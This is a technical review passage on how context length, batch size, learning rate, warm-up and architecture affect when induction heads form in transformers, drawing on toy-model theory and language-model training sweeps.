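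### The quadratic bound

In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the model sees $N$ item-label pairs and then one of the items again, so a sequence has $2N+1$ tokens. Three parameters matter: $r$ for the output, $m$ for matching and $p$ for attention to the previous item. On the plateau, and for large $N$, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx\frac{1-r}{N} \qquad \frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{r\,e^{p}}{2N^2} \qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

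The output parameter reaches 1/2 at a time of about $0.69N$. Matching takes much longer because both attention layers weaken its signal. When the layers are untrained, the correct label puts only about $1/(2N)$ of its attention on its own item in the first layer, and the query puts about $1/(2N)$ of its attention on the correct label in the second. Better matching lowers the loss only through both steps, so the gradient with respect to $m$ shrinks as $1/N^2$.

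For most of the wait, $r$ is close to 1. The third equation gives $p\approx m^2/2$, and putting this into the second gives

$$t\approx 2N^2\int_0^{m}e^{-x^2/2}\,dx$$

Matching reaches 1/2 at about $0.96N^2$. Attention to the previous item reaches 1/2 when $m$ is 1, at about $1.71N^2$, which is when Muşat and colleagues count the head as present. The integral cannot exceed 1.25, so even under a stricter criterion the wait ends at about $2.5N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore quadruples the wait.

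The constants come from this rough sketch. The proof establishes only the rates of growth, which are linear in $N$ for the output parameter and quadratic for the other two. Muşat and colleagues checked this by measuring when each parameter passed 1/2 for different values of $N$, and the total time followed the quadratic curve.

The bound assumes that the query always matches the last pair, where the first layer spreads its attention over the most tokens. Labels nearer the start of the sequence have fewer earlier tokens to average over, so if the query could match any pair, the same reasoning suggests that the wait would grow slightly more slowly, roughly as $N^2/\log N$.

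### One attention pattern instead of two

The minimal model of Zucchet and colleagues has to learn only one attention pattern. It must find one relevant vector among $T$ and learn a linear function of its $d$ components. Without repetition, their plateau formula becomes

$$t_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

Apart from the logarithm, the wait is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, where $T$ is the context length and $d$ is the dimension. The factor of $T$ appears because untrained attention gives the relevant vector a weight of $1/T$. The wait also depends on $d$ because each example carries information about only one of the $d$ directions in which the model must learn the function.

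Simulations of the minimal model agree almost perfectly with the theory, with a plateau that grows as $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$. Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers with Adam on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector could be anywhere in the sequence and an extra input feature marked it. The plateau grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$. Doubling the sequence length made it 1.7 times as long, where the theory predicts slightly more than 2, and doubling the dimension made it 2.4 times as long, where the theory predicts about 1.4. The theory correctly predicts the direction of both effects but not the exponents, which Zucchet and colleagues found depend on the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, for example, learning was much slower and depended more strongly on the difficulty of the task.

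Their associative-recall experiments test the theory on induction heads. With $N$ pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the time until the ability emerged fitted

$$t\approx 0.55\,V^{0.79}N^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait 4.8 times as long, slightly worse than the fourfold increase under the quadratic bound. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model must learn two attention patterns together, and each adds to it. The two patterns did form in a single transition. But if each contributed the 0.80 measured for a single pattern, the total would be only 1.6. Either the contributions are not additive, or the exponent for one pattern is higher in this task.

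Doubling the vocabulary makes induction heads take 1.7 times as long to form. This supports an earlier guess by Singh and colleagues that a larger vocabulary would delay them. Zucchet and colleagues think the effect is fairly mild because the residual stream already carries each token's identity forward, which leaves less for the output weights to learn.

If the same exponent held for language models, replacing GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with LLaMA-3's 128,000 would roughly double the number of updates before the onset. This is a large extrapolation because the pairings in the recall task are random, whereas a small set of common tokens makes up most of the text used to train language models.

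### When the answer occurs many times

Gibson and colleagues derived a much weaker dependence on context length for random Markov chains with ten states. A longer sequence contains more distractors, but also more occurrences of the current state. About a tenth of all positions follow an earlier occurrence, whatever the length. The second layer's untrained attention therefore gives these useful positions a constant share, and only the first layer weakens the signal as the context grows.

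At position $i$, an untrained first layer gives the previous state a share of $1/i$. Averaged over a sequence of $N$ states, this is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1i\approx\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

The matching parameter grows at a rate proportional to this average, so the wait is proportional to $N/\ln N$. The logarithm comes from the early positions, where there are few states to average over and the signal is relatively strong.

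Previous-state attention also grows from the start, but more slowly, because the chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state before the current one. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by resampling the second-to-last state in each sequence, previous-state attention at first grew only through its link to matching. The matching parameter grew steadily with or without the resampling, which supports their claim that matching mainly determines how long the wait lasts.

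This calculation assumes that the loss covers only the prediction after the last state. Language models learn from a prediction at every position, and many of those positions have short contexts. Averaging the signal over all context lengths up to $N$ gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\ln n}{n}\approx\frac{(\ln N)^2}{2N}$$

and a wait proportional to $N/(\ln N)^2$. If the length doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the wait becomes about 1.8 times as long with the loss on the last prediction only, and about 1.65 times as long with the loss on every prediction.

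The optimiser makes a larger difference. Gibson and colleagues tested the two formulas in a less simplified network, with learned embeddings and attention matrices and an MLP at the output. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the onsets followed both formulas. With AdamW and a loss on every prediction, the onset hardly depended on context length. They explain that AdamW divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so if a longer context shrinks both by the same factor, the factor cancels.

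Longer sequences still delayed the induction head when the model was trained with AdamW and a loss on only the last prediction. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, since each batch of 64 sequences gave only 64 predictions. AdamW can compensate for a small gradient, but not for one that is small compared with its noise. A loss on every prediction gives $N$ times as many predictions per batch, which averages out much of the noise. Sampling noise might also explain why the transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained with Adam still needed more training for longer sequences, because their loss also covered only one answer per sequence.

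These results depend on how the network encodes position. The networks above add a learned bias to the attention score for each distance between two positions. Many current language models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Gibson and colleagues' predictions failed for networks trained with rotary embeddings and AdamW.

A longer context also changes how much an induction head can improve predictions. In the Markov-chain task, the head's estimates improve with more examples to count. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of ideal versions of the competing strategies on a set of 128 chains. Recognising the chain from pair counts nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states. Counting transitions within the sequence, as an induction head does, comes close to that performance only after about 10,000 states. But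 as sequences get longer, transition counting overtakes the cruder form of memorising, which uses single-state counts. Longer contexts can therefore delay the head's formation while making it more useful than its earliest competitor.

### The sweep in language models

Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer, 50-million-parameter models on web text with context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens, doubling the length each time. Every run used batches of 16 sequences and lasted a billion tokens. No induction heads formed at 4, 8 or 16 tokens. At longer context lengths, they began to form after fewer updates with each doubling, and the rise after onset was steeper.

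For four of the lengths, they repeated the run with two more random seeds. The averages over three seeds are:

| Context length | Tokens per update | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens | Exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | about 20,300 | about 21 million | |
| 256 | 4,096 | about 6,700 | about 28 million | −0.80 |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | about 3,210 | about 53 million | −0.53 |
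| 2,048 | 32,768 | about 2,870 | about 94 million | −0.16 |

A regression over all the models gives an exponent of −0.62 for the number of updates as a function of context length. According to this fit, doubling the context multiplies the number of updates by 0.65 and the number of tokens by 1.30. With the other three measures of induction, the factor for updates is between 0.58 and 0.72.

The last column, calculated from the averages, shows that one exponent doesn't describe the whole range. Doubling the context helps a great deal when the context is short but very little when it is long. The gain from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens is about 340 updates, which is uncertain because the checkpoints in that part of the longer run are about 300 updates apart.

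The measurements at short context lengths have problems too. At 64 tokens, the checkpoints around the onset are almost 10,000 updates apart. Every run also raised the learning rate to its full value over the first 1% of its updates, which took about 9,800 updates at a context length of 64 but only about 300 at 2,048. This slower increase may cause some of the delay with short contexts, but its effect is too small to account for a sevenfold difference.

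The table below compares the sweep with the toy results, all counted in training time or updates.

| Setting | Growth of the wait | Effect of doubling the context |
|---|---|---|
| Item-label pairs, three-parameter model (Muşat and colleagues) | $N^2$ | × 4 |
| Associative recall, transformers (Zucchet and colleagues) | $N^{2.25}$ | × 4.8 |
| One relevant vector, transformers with Adam (Zucchet and colleagues) | $T^{0.80}$ | × 1.7 |
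| Markov chains, last prediction only, plain gradient descent (Gibson and colleagues) | $N/\log N$ | × 1.8 |
| Markov chains, every prediction, plain gradient descent (Gibson and colleagues) | $N/(\log N)^2$ | × 1.65 |
| Markov chains, every prediction, AdamW (Gibson and colleagues) | about constant | about × 1 |
| Web text, every prediction (Aoyama and colleagues) | $C^{-0.62}$ | × 0.65 |

The toy result gets closer to the language-model result as the task and training method become more like language modelling. Recurring answers, a loss at every position and an adaptive optimiser are enough to remove the delay, but they don't explain why induction heads form earlier with longer contexts in real text.

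### Why the shortest contexts fail

The pattern that an induction head completes fits in four tokens, as in A B A B, where the second B copies the first. Tom Lieberum, an interpretability researcher, found that induction heads can form on synthetic data with a context length of 4. The failure in the sweep must therefore come from what short passages of web text contain, or from the length of the runs.

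Short passages contain almost nothing to copy. Aoyama and colleagues found that more than 95% of passages of 4, 8 or 16 tokens had no repeated pair. We can estimate from their averages for frequency and reliability that about one token in 1,000 completes a repeated pair at a context length of 16, compared with about one in 80 at 64 tokens and about one in 11 at 2,048.

A billion tokens at a context length of 16 would still include roughly a million completed pairs, so the total number of examples is unlikely to be the obstacle. Their small share of each update seems more important, because the model can reduce its loss much more by learning common word pairs. Training for longer might eventually produce an induction head.

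### Three effects of a longer context

According to Aoyama and colleagues, lengthening the context puts more tokens into each update, increases the number of repeated pairs, and makes the earlier occurrence harder to find.

More tokens per update make the gradient less noisy but not larger, because the loss is an average over tokens. The theory of Muşat and colleagues does not include this benefit, since it assumes that every update averages over all possible sequences. More tokens should also stop helping once the noise is small, which fits the flattening in the sweep.

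The second effect is absent from the item-label and recall tasks, because their contexts contain one useful pair regardless of length. In text, a longer context gives more tokens an earlier occurrence to copy from and makes copying more reliable. These gains also slow as the context grows. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, reliability rises only from 0.07 to 0.17 while the context grows 32-fold.

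The toy tasks mainly measure the third effect, harder retrieval. This effect may be milder in natural text because repeats tend to be close together. Muşat and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that burstiness reduces the effective context length by bringing related items closer, and that suitable position embeddings might do the same.

Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier onset to the extra tokens per update, and the steeper rise after it to the extra repeats. The first claim is plausible but hard to confirm from their data, because giving each update 32 times as many tokens brought the onset forward by a factor of about 4 when they raised the batch size, but about 7 when they raised the context length.

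The difference might mean that extra repeats help more than harder retrieval hurts. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant shift in the onset when they changed repetition alone, but they could only compare runs in which 40% to 100% of passages had a repeated pair, because no heads formed at 30%. That range is narrower than the one in the context sweep, where the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair rises about sevenfold as context length grows from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Alternatively, extra tokens might help more when an update has few to begin with. The context sweep started from 1,024 tokens per update, and the batch-size comparison from 16,384.

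A series of four training runs could separate the effects, with one change at each step:

| Training sequences in each update | Tokens per update | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 passages of 64 tokens | 1,024 | |
| 512 passages of 64 tokens | 32,768 | More tokens per update |
| The same 512 passages, joined at random into 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 32,768 | More positions to search |
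| 16 continuous passages of 2,048 tokens | 32,768 | More useful repeats |

The warm-up would have to last the same number of updates in every run. The third step is imperfect because unrelated passages share common words, which would add some repeats that are not reliably followed by the same token. A generated corpus could avoid this by giving each passage its own set of tokens. If the toy models describe retrieval correctly, the onset should come later in the third run than in the second.

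### A possible reversal at long contexts

If the first two effects level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, the onset should eventually move later again. Aoyama and colleagues may have seen this in a second series of runs, with a batch size of 128 and context lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens, where the onset appeared to come later at the longest contexts. They offer harder retrieval as a plausible explanation but say they don't know whether it is the cause or whether the reversal would appear in other settings.

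The measurement is also coarse. At a context length of 4,096 tokens, each update contains about 524,000 tokens, so checkpoints 100 million tokens apart are about 190 updates apart. Onset came at about 970 updates with a batch of this size and a context length of 1,024 tokens, so a reversal of less than about 20% would be hard to detect.

If the reversal is real, the exponent of −0.62 applies only to shorter contexts, as Aoyama and colleagues point out. The exponent also predicts too early an onset for the small models in which researchers first saw the abrupt transition. Those models had a context length of 8,192 and about 128 sequences per update. Given an onset at 970 updates for a context length of 1,024, the exponent predicts an onset at about 270 updates for them, but they took between 1,000 and 3,000. The long context may not be the cause of the delay, because their training data were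 different and their learning rate was still rising for roughly the first 1,500 updates.

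## Batch size, learning rate and a formula for the onset

A larger batch only puts more tokens into each update, while a longer context changes several things at once, so batch size is the cleaner way to test how much the number of tokens per update matters. Researchers have combined batch size and context length in a formula that predicts the onset from the training settings alone.

### How batch size moves the onset

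Early evidence came from research on human reading. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) asked why language models predict people's reading times best early in training and then get worse. Earlier work had placed this peak in accuracy at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it coincides with the formation of specialised attention heads, so they trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and compared them with the public Pythia models. In three of four collections of reading data, the timing of the peak shifted with the timing of the heads' formation.

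Aoyama and Wilcox dated induction heads by the first checkpoint at which the best prefix-matching score passed a threshold. A two-layer model with a batch size of 4 and a context length of 1,024 passed it at 64 million tokens, and the Pythia models at about 2 billion. The small model took more updates to get there, about 15,600 compared with about 950 for the Pythia models, which train on about 2 million tokens per update. The comparison is rough because the models and data also differ, and the checkpoints near these points are a factor of two apart. They concluded that the onset depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens, and left the exact relation to later work.

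They also trained models with a penalty on the attention pattern that induction heads use. In these models, the best prefix-matching score stayed close to zero for 10 billion tokens, but in-context learning got sharply worse for a while at around 64 million tokens, when the heads formed in the ordinary model. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying had begun to emerge and briefly raised the penalty. If so, the penalty stopped the heads from developing without changing when training first favoured them.

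Aoyama and colleagues then trained two-layer models with eight batch sizes from 4 to 512, each on a billion tokens of web text with a context length of 1,024. With every increase in batch size, the onset came after fewer updates. The slope after the onset showed no clear trend with batch size (a rank correlation of 0.29, p = 0.49), whereas longer contexts had made it steeper.

They repeated three of these batch sizes with two more random seeds. The averages show how quickly the benefit shrinks:

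| Batch size | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens | Exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3,210 | about 53 million | |
| 128 | about 970 | about 127 million | −0.58 |
| 512 | about 810 | about 426 million | −0.13 |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 sequences reduces the number of updates before induction heads form by more than two thirds. Increasing it from 128 to 512 reduces the number of updates by about a sixth but more than triples the number of tokens.

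In these results, the number of tokens and the number of updates before induction heads form both change several-fold with the batch size. The steady accumulation that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found within single runs therefore does not mean that the heads form after a fixed number of tokens or updates.

### Deriving the formula

Aoyama and colleagues assumed that the onset in updates, $U$, is a power law in the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation, which they fitted by ordinary least squares:

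$$U=e^{\alpha}B^{\beta}C^{\gamma} \qquad \ln U=\alpha+\beta\ln B+\gamma\ln C$$

The fit used 35 models:

| Models | Number | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with 50 million parameters | 15 | Batch sizes 4 to 512, context lengths 32 to 2,048 |
| GPT-2 with 125 million parameters | 7 | Batch sizes 16 to 256, context lengths 32 to 2,048 |
| GPT-2 with 350 million parameters | 7 | Batch sizes 16 to 256, context lengths 32 to 2,048 |
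| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 6 | Batch size 1,024, context length 2,048 |

They left out the three shortest context lengths, at which no heads formed. The result was

$$U=e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

The 95% confidence intervals are −0.452 to −0.286 for the batch exponent and −0.760 to −0.471 for the context exponent. The number of tokens $N$ equals $UBC$, so each exponent increases by one when the onset is in tokens:

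$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore multiplies the number of updates by 0.77 and the number of tokens by 1.55.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the coefficients before rounding give

$$\ln U=13.263-0.3689\ln 16-0.6155\ln 1024=7.974$$

The formula predicts onset at about 2,900 updates, or about 48 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per update. Across the three seeds, the heads began to form at an average of about 3,210 updates, or 53 million tokens, which is about 10% later than predicted.

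The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. In their February 2026 preprint, Aoyama and colleagues give it as 750,000, which does not match the coefficient printed beside it. Using 750,000 makes all predicted onsets about 31% later and puts the onset in the example above at about 3,800 updates. The conference version gives only the exponential form.

Aoyama and colleagues interpret the constant as a required amount of training. Rearranging the formula gives

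$$U\,B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}=\text{constant}$$

They call the left-hand side the number of "token-weighted updates". An update with more text counts for more, but less than proportionally. In this fit the context exponent is clearly larger than the other exponent, perhaps because longer passages also contain more repeats. The two would be equal if only the number of tokens per update mattered.

The first version of the regression also included the number of parameters. Its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval of −0.130 to 0.125 (p = 0.97), and removing it hardly changed the other two exponents. The best estimate is that model size has no effect, but the interval is fairly wide, so a model ten times as large could need anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. With onset measured by mean rank, the estimate is about 35% more updates for a tenfold increase in model size, which is also not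 significant (p = 0.19).

### Testing the formula's precision

Across the 35 models, the predicted and observed onsets in tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This is less impressive than it looks, because both contain the factor $BC$, which Aoyama and colleagues know exactly and which varies several thousandfold. Even a poor prediction of the number of updates would therefore give a high correlation in tokens. For the six settings with three seeds, assuming that every model needs the same number of updates gives a correlation of about 0.98 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed token counts, the same as with the fitted formula.

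Cross-validation is a stricter test, because it predicts updates for models that the fit has not used. Aoyama and colleagues divided the 35 models into five groups of seven, fitted the formula to four groups and predicted the fifth. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. They did this for all four measures of induction:

| Measure | Batch exponent | Context exponent | $R^2$ in the five held-out groups |
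|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.37 | −0.62 | 0.77, 0.90, 0.93, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81 |
| Accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | 0.79, 0.91, 0.83, 0.94, 0.94 |
| Mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.84, 0.71, 0.89, 0.86, 0.59 |

These results are good, so the formula does capture real differences in the number of updates, but they mostly show that it can interpolate. The six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so unless they were all in the same group, the fit already included other models with the same settings as the ones it was predicting.

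The exponents also depend on the measure used. When the batch size rises from 16 to 512, the formula for prefix matching predicts onset after 3.6 times fewer updates, while the formula for accuracy predicts 7.8 times fewer. With mean rank, the batch and context exponents are almost equal, so the onset depends almost entirely on the number of tokens per update. The apparent extra benefit of a longer context could therefore be partly due to the choice of measure.

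The prediction errors for prefix matching show where the formula fails. The predictions here are calculated from the fitted coefficients, and the observed values are averages over three seeds:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,210 | −10% |
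| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,870 | −34% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | +39% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 0% |

The fit included models with these settings, so errors in new settings could easily be larger. The errors also look systematic. Under a power law, each doubling of the batch or context reduces the number of updates by the same percentage, but the observed reductions shrink as either one grows. A single exponent has to average over the steep and flat parts of the curve.

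This may explain why the batch exponent changed when Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to these six settings, once for each seed. The batch exponent averaged −0.47, outside the original 95% interval, with a standard deviation of only 0.026 between seeds. The context exponent hardly changed, at −0.59. The refit omits the two smallest batch sizes and the Pythia models, which have the largest batches. The choice of settings therefore affects the batch exponent much more than the random seed does.

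The product form is another assumption. The main sweeps varied the batch size at one context length and the context length at one batch size, because a full grid would have taken many more training runs. These sweeps can't show whether a larger batch helps more when the context is short, as one would expect if larger batches and longer contexts both mainly reduce noise.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

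The gradient in each update is an average over the $B$ sequences in the batch. It equals the true gradient $G$ plus a random error whose average squared size is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients from single sequences. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical error. Once the error is small compared with $G$, a larger batch improves the update very little.

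McCandlish and colleagues turned this into an estimate of the useful batch size in 2018. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, set out the assumptions behind it, which are plain stochastic gradient descent and a loss with the same curvature $h$ in every direction. Under these assumptions, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on average by

$$-\eta\,|G|^2+\frac{h\eta^2}{2}\left(|G|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

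With the best choice of $\eta$, the loss falls by

$$\frac{|G|^2}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1+B_n/B} \qquad B_n=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

$B_n$ is the gradient noise scale. If it stays roughly constant, the number of updates needed to reach a given point is proportional to $1+B_n/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Doubling a batch far smaller than $B_n$ almost halves the number of updates and uses hardly any extra tokens, while doubling one far larger than $B_n$ saves almost no updates and nearly doubles the tokens. The critical batch size is the size above which larger batches start to waste tokens.

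This curve describes the sweep better than a power law does. Fitting it to the onsets at batch sizes of 16 and 512 gives

$$U\approx 740\left(1+\frac{54}{B}\right)$$

For a batch size of 128, this formula predicts onset after about 1,050 updates, close to the observed 970, while the power law predicts 1,350. A single prediction is weak evidence. As batch size grows, the formula's prediction levels off at about 740 updates while the power law's falls towards zero, so the power law should predict onsets that are too early for very large batches.

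The minimum probably depends on the learning rate. The derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, but Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate, 0.0005, throughout. With Adam, Merrill and colleagues multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when they make the batch $k$ times larger. By that rule, a batch of 512 would need 5.7 times the rate for a batch of 16. Some of the flattening may come from leaving the rate unchanged.

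Adam's scaling of updates may also explain why the fitted exponent is around −0.4. Adam divides each update by the typical gradient size. When noise dominates, a larger batch shrinks that size, so the useful part of each step grows as $\sqrt{B}$, which would give an exponent of −0.5. When there is little noise, the exponent should be close to zero. The exponent of −0.58 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 is slightly steeper than the −0.5 limit from this rough argument, but the onset at 16 is uncertain because the checkpoints are about 600 updates apart.

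Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly in the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from each of several checkpoints for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. The critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so the 54 in the curve above is best treated as a fitted number.

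Induction heads form early in training, when the critical batch size is still small, which helps explain why large batches use so many extra tokens before the onset. The critical batch size was also similar in the two OLMo models, as one would expect if model size has little effect on the onset. But each test used 2 billion tokens, more than Aoyama and colleagues used for an entire run, so the method is too coarse to give a critical batch size for the onset itself.

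Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to start training with a small batch and double its size twice as the critical batch size grew. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43% fewer updates. A schedule like this should also produce induction heads after fewer tokens than training with the large batch from the start, but the researchers did not track the heads.

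### Early onset and final loss

An earlier onset does not always mean a better model. Aoyama and colleagues compared the onset, measured in updates, with the validation loss after a billion tokens of training. They validated every model on 64-token passages so that models trained with longer contexts could not use more information. As the batch size rose from 4 to 64, the heads formed earlier and the final loss fell. Beyond 64, the onset continued to move slightly earlier but the loss rose again, so the plot of loss against onset is V-shaped.

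Aoyama and colleagues explain this by the critical batch size. All the runs train on the same number of tokens, so larger batches mean fewer updates. Up to the critical batch size, more accurate gradients make up for the smaller number of updates. A batch of 4 gives about 244,000 updates and a batch of 64 about 15,300, but a batch of 512 gives only 1,900.

The V doesn't show that the timing of the heads affects the final loss, because batch size changes both. The best batch size of 64 probably doesn't hold generally either. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues in which the critical batch, in tokens, is $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ for a run of $D$ tokens. For a run of a billion tokens, the critical batch is about 390,000 tokens, or 380 sequences of 1,024, which is about six times the best batch in the sweep. Part of the gap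 may come from different definitions, and part from the fixed learning rate, which puts the larger batches at a disadvantage.

### Schedules tied to the length of the run

The peak learning rate was the same in all the GPT-2 runs, but the schedule changed with the batch size. The rate rose during the first 1% of updates and then fell along a cosine curve until the end of the run. Larger batches leave fewer updates in a billion tokens, so they compress the whole schedule. The last column here is a calculation that assumes the rate falls to zero by the end:

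| Batch size | Warm-up, in updates | Onset, in updates | Learning rate at onset, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 610 | about 3,210 | 99% |
| 128 | about 76 | about 970 | 96% |
| 512 | about 19 | about 810 | 61% |

The slow warm-up delays runs with small batches. If each update counts in proportion to its learning rate, the warm-up is equivalent to losing about 300 full-rate updates at a batch size of 16 and about 10 at 512. The difference is roughly an eighth of the 2,400-update gap between the two batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, the warm-up lasts about 2,440 updates, so it could matter more.

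The falling learning rate instead delays the onset at the largest batch size. By the same weighting, the 810 updates at batch size 512 count as only about 700. Correcting for both effects changes the exponent between 128 and 512 from −0.13 to about −0.20 and leaves the exponent between 16 and 128 at about −0.55. The benefit of larger batches still shrinks, but less abruptly than in the raw numbers.

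The formula therefore depends on the planned length of the run, although length is not one of its variables. If the same model had a budget of 10 billion tokens and the same percentages, its warm-up would last ten times as many updates. At a batch size of 16, that would be about 6,100 updates, almost twice the number observed before induction heads appeared, so the onset would probably come later.

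### Learning rate and warm-up

For plain gradient descent with small steps, halving the learning rate should double the number of updates before the onset. The only direct test found for language models gives a less simple answer. Qu and Liu (2026), in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, a blog post, trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared three learning rates, each with no warm-up and with a warm-up of 100 updates:

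| Learning rate | No warm-up | Warm-up of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.0006 | No induction heads | Induction heads |
| 0.006 | No induction heads | No induction heads |

Qu and Liu trained the runs without warm-up for 50,000, 5,000 and 500 updates, so that the learning rate times the number of updates was always 3. If the learning rate only set the speed of training, all three runs should have reached about the same stage. With warm-up, the run at the highest rate still formed no heads when they extended it to 5,000 updates.

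Of the warm-up lengths tried at the middle learning rate, 100 updates produced the earliest heads. Adding a cosine decay after the warm-up had little effect, and heads still formed at a learning rate of 0.0006 but not at 0.006.

Warm-up probably helped by preventing early damage. It cannot have helped by adding training, since a 100-update warm-up amounts to only about 50 updates at the full rate. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warm-up mainly moves the model gradually into regions where the loss is less sharply curved and large steps are safe. In the paper's experiments, warm-ups of 1% to 5% of training left the loss curves noisy, and a 10% warm-up made them noticeably smoother.

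*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) finds that a long warm-up slows early progress but can make a higher learning rate usable. The rate of 0.006 might therefore have produced induction heads if the warm-up had lasted more than 100 updates. Because of this trade-off, induction heads would form earliest at an intermediate warm-up length, which would differ for each learning rate.

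Qu and Liu appear to have trained one model for each setting, so their results are preliminary. The failure of induction heads to form without warm-up may also be specific to their setup. Induction heads did form in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained with a batch size of 512, a similar learning rate and only about 19 updates of warm-up.

### Optimiser and weight decay

The optimiser can change the exponents as well as the constant. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, longer contexts delayed the onset under plain gradient descent but hardly affected it under AdamW when the loss covered every position. A formula fitted to models trained with one optimiser may therefore not apply to models trained with another.

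Muon is a likely candidate for such a difference. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that all directions in the matrix change by similar amounts. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares it with AdamW in two language models and two image models, starting each pair from the same weights. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal amounts of data, but AdamW was ahead on language with equal training time. Muon might shorten the plateau by enlarging updates in the directions with tiny gradients, which the induction circuit needs early on. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only overall performance.

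Evidence on weight decay is weaker still, because all the GPT-2 runs behind the formula used the same value, 0.1. Weight decay could lengthen the plateau by shrinking the weights, since each part of the circuit receives a gradient in proportion to the strength of the others. A calculation suggests that this effect is modest at 0.1. If the decay works as in AdamW, each update at the peak learning rate shrinks the weights by 0.005%, leaving aside the gradient's effect, which adds up to about 15% over 3,210 updates. The delay could be substantial with much stronger decay, or with small batches, which need many more updates.

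## Number of layers and changes to attention

In an ordinary transformer, the key at B contains information about the preceding A only after an earlier layer has copied it there. If learning this step takes up much of the time before induction heads form, they should form sooner in an architecture that has the step built in.

### Why one layer is not enough

With only one layer, no key can encode the preceding token, and extra heads don't help, because each has the same blind spot.

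A one-layer model could in principle get around this by brute force, packing the whole context into the heads' outputs and leaving the MLP to look up the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, derived how large such a model must be. They consider sequences of the form

$$e_1\,f_1\,e_2\,f_2\,\ldots\,e_k\,f_k\;?$$

Each $f$ is 0 or 1. Every $e$ is 0 except one, which is a question mark, and the model must output the $f$ that follows it. Suppose Alice knows all the $f$s and Bob knows where the question mark is. If only Alice can send a message, her message must contain at least $k$ bits for Bob to be sure of the answer, because she doesn't know which $f$ he needs.

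A one-layer transformer that solves the task would give them a way to communicate. A head's output is a ratio of two sums, and every term in those sums depends on a single token. Alice can therefore add up the terms for the $f$s and send only the totals, and Bob can add the remaining terms and compute the model's answer. With $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, the message takes a constant times $hmp$ bits. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, this gives

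$$hmp=\Omega(n)$$

so the product must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. The proof allows any function before and after the attention step, so a larger MLP cannot help. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough, and the precision only has to grow as $\log n$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols.

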